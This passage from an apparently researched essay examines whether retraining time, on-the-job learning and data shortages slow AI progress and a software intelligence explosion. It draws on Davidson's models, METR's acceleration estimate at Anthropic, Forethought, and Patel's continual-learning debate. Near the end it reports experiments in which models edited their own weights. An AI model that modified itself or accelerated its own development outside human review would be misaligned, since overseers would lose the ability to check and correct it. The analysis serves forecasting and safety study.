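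ARC-AGI-3 also measures only part of adaptation. Each game lasts minutes and has fixed rules and a definite end. Neither people nor models have to remember anything a month later, so a high score doesn't show that learning lasts. A high score does rule out one version of premise 4, namely that AI systems can't learn unfamiliar things on the spot as efficiently as people.

### One worker and a hundred thousand workers

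A workforce can learn slowly even when each worker learns quickly. Suppose a government changes the rules for customs declarations, and 100,000 workers each need ten hours to learn the new ones. If everyone can study a manual at once, the workforce is ready within a week or two, much sooner than an AI model whose weights must contain the new rules. The model would be ready after about four and a half months, if the average wait (L + P/2) is the same as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic's models.

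Workers are ready ahead of the new model by a much smaller margin if they need a teacher. Teaching 100,000 workers in groups of twenty takes 5,000 courses. A hundred trainers who each teach three ten-hour courses a week can finish 300 courses a week, so the last group is ready after almost 17 weeks. The new model is ready about three weeks later. The average worker still finishes after about eight weeks, but training the whole workforce now takes almost as long as a development cycle.

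The model needs far fewer hours of learning than the workers do. The workers spend a million hours in total, which costs 30 million euros at 30 euros an hour. The developer adds the new rules to a training run it would have done anyway, and every copy of the model then has them at once. If a fifth of the workers leave each year, their replacements need another 200,000 hours, whereas a new copy of the model needs none. If there were fifty such changes in a year, each worker would spend 500 hours learning them, more than a quarter of a full-time year. The next model could learn all fifty in the same run, although any mistake it picked up would then be in every copy.

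AI systems can share written lessons without waiting for new weights. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. A second agent, based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42% using manuals the first had written. Bedi's company released the software for these experiments, and the foundation behind the benchmark doesn't accept public games as evidence of general ability. The result is still a useful example of shared learning, because the second agent didn't have to discover everything for itself.

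People share manuals too, but they can't copy skills that take practice. Every music student has to practise for years, but if a developer managed to train such a skill into a model's weights, it could copy those weights in minutes.

The plausibility of premise 4 therefore depends on who has to learn what. The premise is most plausible when a single experienced worker, like the buyer at the start, picks up an unwritten local skill from a few attempts. Such a skill may never appear in a developer's training data, and no other firm needs it. The premise is much less plausible for knowledge that a hundred thousand people need and that someone has already written down.

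### People have slow cycles too

Some human learning runs in cycles that are longer than any AI developer's. Consider a three-year vocational course that takes new students once a year. When an industry starts to need a new skill, the college has to wait six months on average for the next intake, and the students graduate three years later. By the formula for model releases, the average wait is

36 + 6 = 42 months

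even if the college rewrites its syllabus overnight. At its recent average of 74 days, Anthropic would release about 17 Opus models in that time. If a reform changes what children learn in their first year at school, employers will wait more than a decade for its effects.

Colleges can shorten the wait by adding the new skill to the final year, and people already at work can take evening classes. Both are similar to further training an existing model, and they work when the new skill builds on what people already know. They don't help much when an occupation disappears. A customs clerk who wants to become a nurse needs several years of training, including practical work with patients, and many clerks could not afford to go that long without pay.

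## Whether retraining time slows AI-driven research

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over AI research, and each improvement they made to AI software would help them find the next one faster. Progress would keep accelerating even if the developer got no more chips. Retraining could slow this process, because a better training method doesn't make the AI systems doing the research more capable until someone uses it to train their successors, and the large training runs of recent years took about three months.

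Tom Davidson examines this objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought. He concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

### One extra doubling

Davidson measures software progress in doublings, each of which halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model. Let N be the number of doublings it takes for the pace of progress to double. With N = 5, the sixth doubling takes half as long as the first. Davidson's best guess is five, but he thinks N could be as low as two or higher than ten.

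If AI systems need retraining before they benefit from better software, each generation takes two steps, research and a training run. The cycle becomes twice as fast only if both steps take half as long. If research takes half as long after N doublings of software efficiency, the developer needs one more doubling to halve the training run. It uses that doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips, instead of a more capable model with the same compute. The pace therefore doubles after N + 1 doublings.

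In Davidson's model, software becomes infinitely good within a finite time. Real software would reach some other limit first, so the result is best read as the time until that limit. If software doubles every d months at the initial pace, the time is

d · N / ln 2

With d = 1 and N = 5, this comes to 7.2 months. Retraining raises N to N + 1 = 6, which makes the time 8.7 months, or 20% longer. If N is 1, retraining doubles the time, from 1.4 to 2.9 months. Retraining therefore matters most if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly.

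### A simulation with much longer delays

Davidson also simulated the process in a spreadsheet. The simulation begins just after a developer has trained a system that can do all AI research, using 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. The developer then uses half of the same chips to search for better algorithms and the other half to train the system further. In the version without retraining, the developer uses all the chips to search for better algorithms, and every improvement takes effect at once. Software initially doubles roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as when Davidson wrote the note.

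The table shows how many months pass before the model reaches its limit.

| N | Without retraining | With retraining, 30-day first run | With retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The times for N = 1.5 are so short partly because software in that row starts out doubling every half month, compared with every 1.2 and 1.4 months in the other two rows.

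Davidson's description of growth during the simulation doesn't match his figures. He writes that effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows more than threefold by day 100 and a hundredfold by day 200, but his table for the same simulation shows increases of 2.5-fold and 13-fold. The totals in months are safer to use, because at least those without retraining agree with the formula above, which gives 5.2 months for N = 3.

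For N = 3, the N + 1 rule predicts that retraining adds a third to the time, but in the simulation retraining roughly triples the time. The difference comes from the length of training runs when the acceleration begins. The rule assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along as progress sped up, while the simulation combines a run of today's length with software progress already ten times faster. The new system has already trained for 100 days, and matching that with half the chips would take another 200 days at the original efficiency. Early discoveries therefore change the system very little. After a 30-day first run, matching it would take only 60 days.

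Which result is more realistic depends on how suddenly AI research becomes automated. If developers see the acceleration coming, they have good reason to shorten their runs. If software doubles every month, the formula for the longest sensible run, 1/g, gives a limit of about 44 days (g = 12 × ln 2 ≈ 8.3 a year). A developer would be unlikely to start a 100-day run at that pace, but could already be in the middle of one when the acceleration began.

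### How well the assumptions hold

Davidson assumes that developers can keep making training runs shorter, and he warns that retraining would cause much longer delays if they can't. The earlier estimates of critical batch size suggest a minimum of between 5 and 43 days for a large pretraining run. A developer starting with a 90-day run could halve it four times before reaching the lower figure, but only once before reaching the higher one. Algorithms that learn from less text would lower the minimum. Reinforcement learning could raise it, because each update has to wait for the model to finish its attempts.

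Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates what a minimum cycle length would do. In his model, a more capable AI system makes research more productive, but only after a delay τ, the time it takes to turn an improvement into a working successor. Meanwhile, further progress gets harder. The ratio of these two effects is R. If R is above 1, a small gain in capability leads to a larger one in the next cycle. However much research the AI systems do, such a gain can't grow faster than at the rate

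ln R / τ

With R = 2 and a six-month delay, a gain can at most double every six months. With a six-week delay, it could double every six weeks. Burtsev chose his parameters for illustration, so the model can't predict dates. But it supports Davidson's main conclusion, because the delay affects how fast gains grow but not whether R is above 1.

The N + 1 rule also leaves out any overlap between research and training. AI systems doing research could look for the next improvement while a model with the last one is still being trained, as human researchers do now. The rule therefore overstates the delay somewhat, although the old model has to do the research until the new one is ready.

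Other steps could hold up the work instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic found human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps that don't get faster limit how much the whole process speeds up. If programming takes up half of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% of the original time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents also spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Davidson's scenario leaves out these waits because it begins after AI has taken over all this human work. Even then, a cautious developer would want to test each new system before letting it redesign the next.

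Davidson leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient inference. These can be large, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Briefly training an existing model further is also much quicker than training a new one from scratch. If AI researchers made most of their progress in these ways, the time to the limit would be closer to the figures in the column without retraining. Davidson thinks such improvements might even allow a very fast explosion with no new training run.

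Retraining from scratch will therefore probably add less delay than it does in the 100-day simulation, unless training proves hard to shorten or automation arrives very suddenly.

### How much faster research has become

Nobody has yet automated all of AI research. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much of it AI does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, it completes most of the task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says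 Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

Anthropic rated its own work from internal records, including Slack messages. Even if the ratings are right, they measure how the company divides work between people and AI, not how much sooner the work gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up research much if the remaining tasks take most of the time.

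In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Such judgements are hard to check. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

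METR later estimated that capabilities had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For this assessment, it worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to staff, compute data and unpublished test results. According to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3 after allowing for further sources of error. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI and found that growth in compute didn't explain it. If that means 80% of the additional 0.9, AI use alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

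The August statement and the November estimate are compatible, because they use different measures and METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to the website Globaia, these models are the main reason METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The public version leaves out most of the evidence METR considered most useful, which Anthropic removed, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

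The estimate is still better evidence than the company's informal Slack polls, in which some employees thought the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster. It also suggests that three-month training runs haven't prevented AI from speeding up AI research. But a single doubling of pace doesn't show that research will keep accelerating without more people or chips.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

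Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. They define it as one that continues even if the number of researchers, the compute and the other outside inputs stop growing. It happens if

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The first factor compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both roughly triple each year by the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, so this factor is about 1. The third factor, which comes from the relation between training compute and scores on Epoch AI's capability index, is about 6.5. The second factor must therefore be above 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

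To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and later made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Fourfold growth over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold increase, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be only about 4% per point.

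The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The threefold figure for yearly progress covers only pretraining, but Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold that cover all stages of training. The table shows what each estimate implies if research effort triples every year. Its last column applies the same return to research, r, to Davidson's full-automation scenario, in which N = r / (r − 1).

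| Yearly progress in algorithms | Return to research (r) | Productivity gain needed per index point | N under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | No acceleration |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | About 8 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | About 2 |

With tenfold progress, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough, but 4% would not. With threefold progress, even full automation would only keep software improving at a constant rate, so there would be no explosion to delay. The uncertainty about N therefore matters much more than the one doubling that retraining adds.

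Research has also been responding more strongly to gains in capability, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors called their estimates very loose and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

An acceleration could also begin and then end. AI systems are likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others. If two equally expensive processes are necessary and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and progress stalls until someone improves the other process. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program uses half of a chip's peak speed, better code can at most double its speed.

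### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips long before the final training run, because testing a new method usually requires training models with it. Most of these models never reach customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and about 90% for experiments. They cite similar ratios for Chinese developers. Skipping its final runs entirely would have given OpenAI only about 11% more compute for experiments.

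Compute could therefore limit AI-driven research even if retraining took no time. Suppose automation gives a developer a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so assume that researchers account for a third of research effort and experiments for two-thirds. If the two can replace each other reasonably well, economists might write research effort as

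L^(1/3) · E^(2/3)

L is the number of researchers and E the compute for experiments, both relative to their starting levels. A thousandfold increase in L then raises effort tenfold. If the two are poor substitutes, a better description might be

1 / (1/(3L) + 2/(3E))

In this case, effort cannot exceed 1.5 times its starting level, however many AI researchers the developer has. That increase probably couldn't support a dramatic acceleration, although a tenfold increase could.

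Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu, two economists who co-wrote the paper, tried to find out in an earlier study of how developers responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The 90% figure doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI ran a lot of experiments when compute was available, but people with less compute might have chosen their experiments more carefully or learned more from each one.

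How much retraining time slows research depends largely on how large experiments have to be. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a developer has nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs. If testing an idea takes a thousandth of the compute of a final run, the developer can run 9,000 tests for each final run. If it takes a tenth, the developer can run only 90. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements evidently help mainly in large models, so small tests could miss them.

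Better software helps too, since a method that halves the compute needed for a given capability lets the same chips run twice as many experiments at that level. But AI systems doing research also need chips to run, and if total compute stays fixed, those chips are unavailable for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

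In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about bottlenecks, finding that they don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Their model also includes research outside software and the extra investment that growth funds, so it doesn't assume a fixed stock of chips. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. A three-month training run would be a small part of that time.

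Developers could test this directly by randomly assigning more people to some research teams and more compute to others. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, a thousand times as many AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

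## Whether adaptability or development speed holds capability back more

A shortage of compute for experiments delays new models, but the models firms already use could still become more valuable if they learned on the job. One way to judge whether faster development or on-the-job learning matters more is to suppose that the world gets only one of them, starting in December 2026.

In the learning world, every copy of today's models learns from its work as well as a good employee does and keeps what it has learned. Nobody may build a new model, even if an agent becomes an excellent AI researcher who could help. In the fast-development world, weights stay frozen between releases and agents still rely on notes and search. Developers work at twice their present pace, so in December 2028 they have the models they would otherwise have had in December 2030.

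Which world is better after two years may depend on whether we measure economic use (the paid work firms hand over to AI) or general capability (how well a model handles hard problems it hasn't met before). The firm with the refund memo cares mostly about economic use, while a developer that wants to automate research needs general capability.

### Jobs made of local knowledge

By June 2025, Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated their work five out of ten. He was more bothered that their work didn't improve, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his taste and his audience. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that AI would automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because data on the tasks is easy to collect. Patel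 estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

Patel compares written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at her first mistake and writing notes for the next, who has never held the instrument. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He had also seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo an improvement they had spent a long time on together, because the summary of their session didn't explain the reason for it.

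In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. The AI researcher called this a textbook image recognition problem that would be easy to train for. But Patel argues that a laboratory can't set up a training project for every small judgement, and slide preparation differs between laboratories. He says workers are valuable because they learn many such judgements without anyone building a training loop for each.

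Whether adaptability or development speed holds capability back more depends on how many steps of a task require local knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has twenty independent steps and fails if any one goes wrong. An agent gets 95% of general steps right but only 50% of local ones. Learning on the job raises the local figure to 95%, while faster development raises the general figure to 99%. If one step is local, the agent completes the task 41% of the time with faster development and 36% with learning on the job. If two are local, faster development gives only 21%, while learning on the job still gives 36%.

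| Task | Success today | Learning world | Fast-development world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five local steps | 1.4% | 36% | 2.7% |
| One local step | 19% | 36% | 41% |
| Five local steps, with notes that raise them to 80% | 15% | 36% | 28% |

A few local steps can make learning far more valuable than a better model, but good notes remove most of that advantage. If better models also used notes better, and so got 90% of local steps right, the fast-development world would reach 51% in the last row and overtake the learning world.

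The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks notes and tools can do much more than Patel believes. Patel had found that a model's suggestions for an essay became good after he had rewritten about four paragraphs. Mowshowitz suggests giving the model a collection of such rewrites at the start, and recording the reason for an improvement to a program in a comment beside the code. He also notes that firms spend heavily on people, some of whom bring in no profit for years, while hardly anyone has put comparable effort into adapting an AI model to one job. In his view, today's models would transform the economy even if they never learned on the job, because firms would reorganise work around what the models can do.

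These replies are good when somebody has already written the examples down. Even labelled pictures of the macrophages could go into a prompt. But somebody has to notice that the slides are a problem and collect the pictures, then do the same for the other ninety-nine judgements, which a good employee does without being asked.

### Training once or learning many times

Developers currently teach models many skills before release. They buy practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in a spreadsheet. Patel sees a contradiction in this, because the effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and human-level AI is not close if they won't.

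Developers also have an ordinary commercial reason to train skills into models, which the dilemma leaves out. A skill that sells this year is worth training even if models could learn it on their own in three years. Training centrally can also be much cheaper. Suppose it costs a developer a million dollars to train a skill into a model, while each firm's agent could learn it on the job for 100 dollars. Central training is then cheaper once more than 10,000 firms need the skill. Many more firms than that need spreadsheet skills, but only one laboratory needs its particular way of preparing slides. Patel accepts the argument for browsers and other common tools, but disagrees about how much of a job consists of using them.

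A firm could also copy an agent that had spent six months learning its procedures. Patel imagines agents in every occupation combining what they learn, so that one AI in effect learns every job at once. He thinks this could produce something like a superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. A million agents working for a year would gain a million years of experience between them. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, 30 to 50% of a developer's compute goes to inference, but the experience this produces currently does almost nothing to improve the model.

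Combining experience is much harder than copying it. Two agents that have learned different things have different weights, and averaging those weights may not produce a model with both skills. Patel relays AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents bring their experience back to a central model, which trains on it in batches. This is a development cycle with better data, so the learning world as defined above, which allows copying but bans development, would have to relax that ban to include it.

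Patel also expects diminishing returns from adding more agents. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything the others hadn't. He suspects that the benefit follows a power law in the number of agents. Nobody has measured the exponent, but if it were 0.1, going from a thousand agents to a million would only double their combined knowledge.

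### Learning without an assembly line

Dupoux and colleagues base their case for adaptability on research into how children and animals learn. Their System A learns by observation. Between six and twelve months, for example, babies get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing those of other languages. Observation works well with large amounts of data, but it provides no way to choose what to look at next and makes it hard to separate causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, as toddlers do when they learn to walk. It can find new solutions but needs a great many attempts.

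Each system could make up for the other's weaknesses. Observation can supply a compact description of the world, so that learning by acting takes fewer attempts, and acting can reveal which correlations are causes. Dupoux and colleagues propose a third component, System M, which would decide when to observe, when to act and which experience to learn from. Engineers currently make those decisions.

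To build such a learner, they propose a two-level search modelled on evolution and childhood. The inner level learns during one simulated lifetime, and the outer level adjusts System M and the starting state of the other two systems to improve the next one. Testing one starting state therefore takes a whole lifetime of learning. TTT-E2E, the method that updates a model's weights while it reads, is trained on a similar principle. Each lifetime is only a single text, but training still took 3.4 times as long.

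The proposal is explicitly a roadmap, and following it would take a lot of compute and many experiments. Someone who fully agrees with its diagnosis could still conclude that the quickest way to adaptable AI is to speed up development, because the learning world starts with an ability that developers have yet to create.

### Letting AI find the learning method

In a reply to Patel's essay, Greenblatt agreed with much of it and also doubted that AI would replace most white-collar workers without further progress. But he thought that something other than an inability to learn on the job limited AI systems at most useful tasks. In June 2025, agents couldn't match software engineers who had three hours for a task, and they usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the improvement came from new models, which supports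 his point. For Patel's podcast, he thought some simple fine-tuning would probably be enough, though nobody sold it as an easy product.

Greenblatt expects developers to automate AI research before AI systems match the sample efficiency of the best human learners. Developers can build many practice environments, spend a lot of compute where feedback is scarce, and train one model on far more experience than any person could have. An automated researcher could then work on sample efficiency itself, so on this view faster development would come first and lead to greater adaptability.

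Patel finds this hard to believe, and compares the plan to the old joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume. People have looked for a general learning algorithm for most of a century, and he doubts that a researcher without a child's ability to learn would find it.

The past year counts against the strongest form of this objection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a roughly twofold acceleration to AI systems, none of which learned like children. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But people still direct the research and AI mostly assists, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Speeding up research that people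 have designed doesn't require the same ability as discovering a new way to learn.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed with Patel mainly about dates. In mid-2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to compress several years of progress into one. He also saw no sharp line between releases and online learning. In *AI 2027*, developers fine-tune their model every week and later every day, on more and more data from real work, until a more elegant method replaces this during 2027.

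Cursor already updates Composer more often than this, every five hours, but the updates don't teach it any one firm's rules. More frequent fine-tuning will lead to learning on the job only if models also learn more from each piece of experience. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on both shorter intervals and the research breakthrough he expects.

### Long memory and the first day on the job

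Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that in-context learning might be enough for continual learning. If an agent adds 30,000 tokens of useful material a day, a context window of 15 million tokens would last

15,000,000 / 30,000 = 500 days

This much text would take about 1.3 terabytes of memory, based on the earlier estimate of 85 gigabytes per million tokens. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips has about 14 terabytes, so it could hold the contexts of about ten such agents at most, and fewer once the model's weights are loaded.

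Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* also treats very long inputs as a possible route to continual learning and reports that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year. Advertised context windows haven't grown that fast. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take about 2 million tokens, roughly twice as many as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI names slow and expensive inference as one obstacle. Another is that reinforcement learning on longer tasks slows research, because each experiment takes longer. Amodei himself told Patel that a model's performance may drop when developers serve it with longer inputs than they trained it on.

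Dwarkesh Podcast uses Meta's Llama 3 70B to explain why Patel thinks knowledge must eventually return to the weights. The model keeps about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. Its weights take up 70 billion × 16 bits and come from 15 trillion training tokens, which makes

(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The context therefore stores about 35 million times as much per token. Patel doesn't see this as an advantage for long-term learning. People forget most of what happened at work and keep a few insights, and he thinks this compression helps them generalise.

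The online commentator Vladimir Nesov separates long memory from what he calls the "first day on the job" problem. Developers might give models a very long context with little loss of quality in 2026 or 2027. An agent could still be poor at an unfamiliar job, because remembering everything doesn't provide a skill it never had. Nesov thinks it would need reinforcement learning on the obscure things that come up in that job. He expects that the first products sold as continual learning may bring in only modest extra revenue and won't on their own produce AGI between 2026 and 2028.

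The agent that negotiates with suppliers shows why he makes the distinction. With a perfect memory, it would know every price a supplier had offered in the past 500 days, but it might still bargain badly. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a model can get through its first day without new weights when it can practise freely and gets quick feedback, but negotiations offer neither.

In the learning world, models have both abilities. Long memory alone would add less, because well-organised notes can already provide much of its benefit.

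### The data an acceleration would need

Part of Patel's objection to automated research is that most jobs leave few records a model could learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses this and three related objections. It divides the future into a period in which AI catches up with human AI researchers, a software intelligence explosion inside data centres, and the spread of AI through the rest of the economy.

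| What might be missing | Forethought's answer | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of records of every job | AI will invent a learning method that needs no more data than a person | AI can do most work in competitive industries within a year after the explosion |
| Ever larger amounts of training data | Better software achieves the same with less data | No significant delay |
| Data of higher quality than experts can supply | AI can make it by thinking for longer and by reinforcement learning | Each step takes perhaps 50% longer |
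| Human writing about newly invented AI techniques | AI can write the material itself or learn from less | Some slowdown, without a separate figure |

Overall, Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

The answer about the amount of data is fairly convincing, because researchers can use the same text in every experiment. But Forethought adds that some better algorithms work only when a model also gets more compute and data. If progress in algorithms were half as fast with training compute held constant, the return to research would also halve. A return of 2.1, the highest figure considered for AI research earlier, would fall to 1.05, barely above 1, the level at which acceleration stops. Forethought counts this as a shortage of compute and accepts that it could block the explosion.

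Data quality is another problem, because experts' demonstrations stop helping once AI is better than the experts. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, but AI that outperforms them has to make better examples than any that exist. Forethought argues that this makes every further step harder by about the same amount, so each step still takes less time than the last.

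With numbers, suppose the first step takes four months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. All the steps together take

4 / (1 − 0.75) = 16 months

If each step takes 50% longer, the total is 24 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the handicap grows by half with every step, each step takes 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. Continued acceleration therefore depends on the handicap staying about the same. Forethought gives a plausible argument that it will, but no measurement. It points out that training data in some fields are already close to the level of top experts. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

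The shortage of writing about new techniques is a problem because AI has poor sample efficiency. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, but a technique that an AI invents next year will start with none. So an AI that had caught up with human researchers might fall behind again once it had changed the field. Forethought thinks that developers can overcome this by having AI generate many varied examples, though this takes compute, and that the problem disappears when AI learns as efficiently as people.

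### The assumption about sample efficiency

Forethought's answer to the shortage of job records depends on AI learning much more sample-efficiently. Collecting enough data would then be quick. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. For a role that only one person fills, AI would have to shadow that person like an apprentice.

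Forethought considers four ways AI could make learning more sample-efficient. It could find better algorithms for training from scratch, make in-context learning far more powerful, turn a little real experience into a lot of practice material, or discover an approach outside current deep learning. Human brains show that efficient learning is possible, and an intelligence explosion would give developers a strong reason to look for it. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved so far.

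A learning method that AI develops on digital tasks would also have to work on messy real-world ones. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer well, even though trained networks transfer badly. For example, AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, the human brain evolved for a life of hunting but can learn string theory.

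The brain is a better example than the others. The transformer has spread from text to images and robot control, but it still needs a lot of data in each new field. AlphaZero needed 44 million games, and a purchasing department has far fewer negotiations than that to learn from. Forethought suggests testing a new method on unfamiliar digital tasks, such as old government computer systems, before relying on it elsewhere. Success on those tasks would be strong evidence that the method would work in other new fields.

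Firms might also refuse to share their data, because a model trained on their methods could help competitors. Forethought expects some firms to sell their data and others to accept exclusive deals, in which AI learns from one firm's data and works only for that firm. Such a deal protects the firm's secrets, but AI would learn more slowly because it couldn't combine experience across firms.

Forethought thinks a lack of data on research judgement and other parts of AI research could significantly delay the automation of that research, and therefore the explosion, particularly if skills from reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly. Patel could accept most of Forethought's argument about what happens after automation and still expect a long wait before it applies.

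### The forecasts for 2026

In August 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Patel expected developers to release an early version in 2026 but thought human-level learning on the job would take another five to ten years.

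A forecast about a satisfying solution is hard to judge. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that he would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and add the new knowledge without overwriting the old. As of early December 2026, no large developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that does this.

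Some products now come closer than anything available when Douglas made his forecast. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory has opened a platform where customers connect an open model to their own software, collect feedback on its work and have it retrained automatically. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to teach models to analyse contracts and value companies. The firm with the refund memo could in principle have its own model on such a platform. But Trajectory hasn't shown that a model learns from as little feedback as an employee does, and a small firm may not produce enough of it to make retraining worthwhile.

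In November, researchers had AI models edit weights directly. At MIT, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Such a large gain from so few changes may mean that the small model already had much of the ability but wasn't using it. Researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities then had a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights, using graded answers to practice problems. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

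That result is far from learning on the job. In eight sessions under the same rules, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Every session began with the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody has independently repeated the experiment.

Douglas's forecast therefore looks wrong if it meant that models would learn as employees do. Amodei's weaker statement could still be true, especially if he meant longer contexts and better notes. Patel's longer estimate has held up better so far, but one year is little evidence about a forecast of five to ten years.

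### After two years

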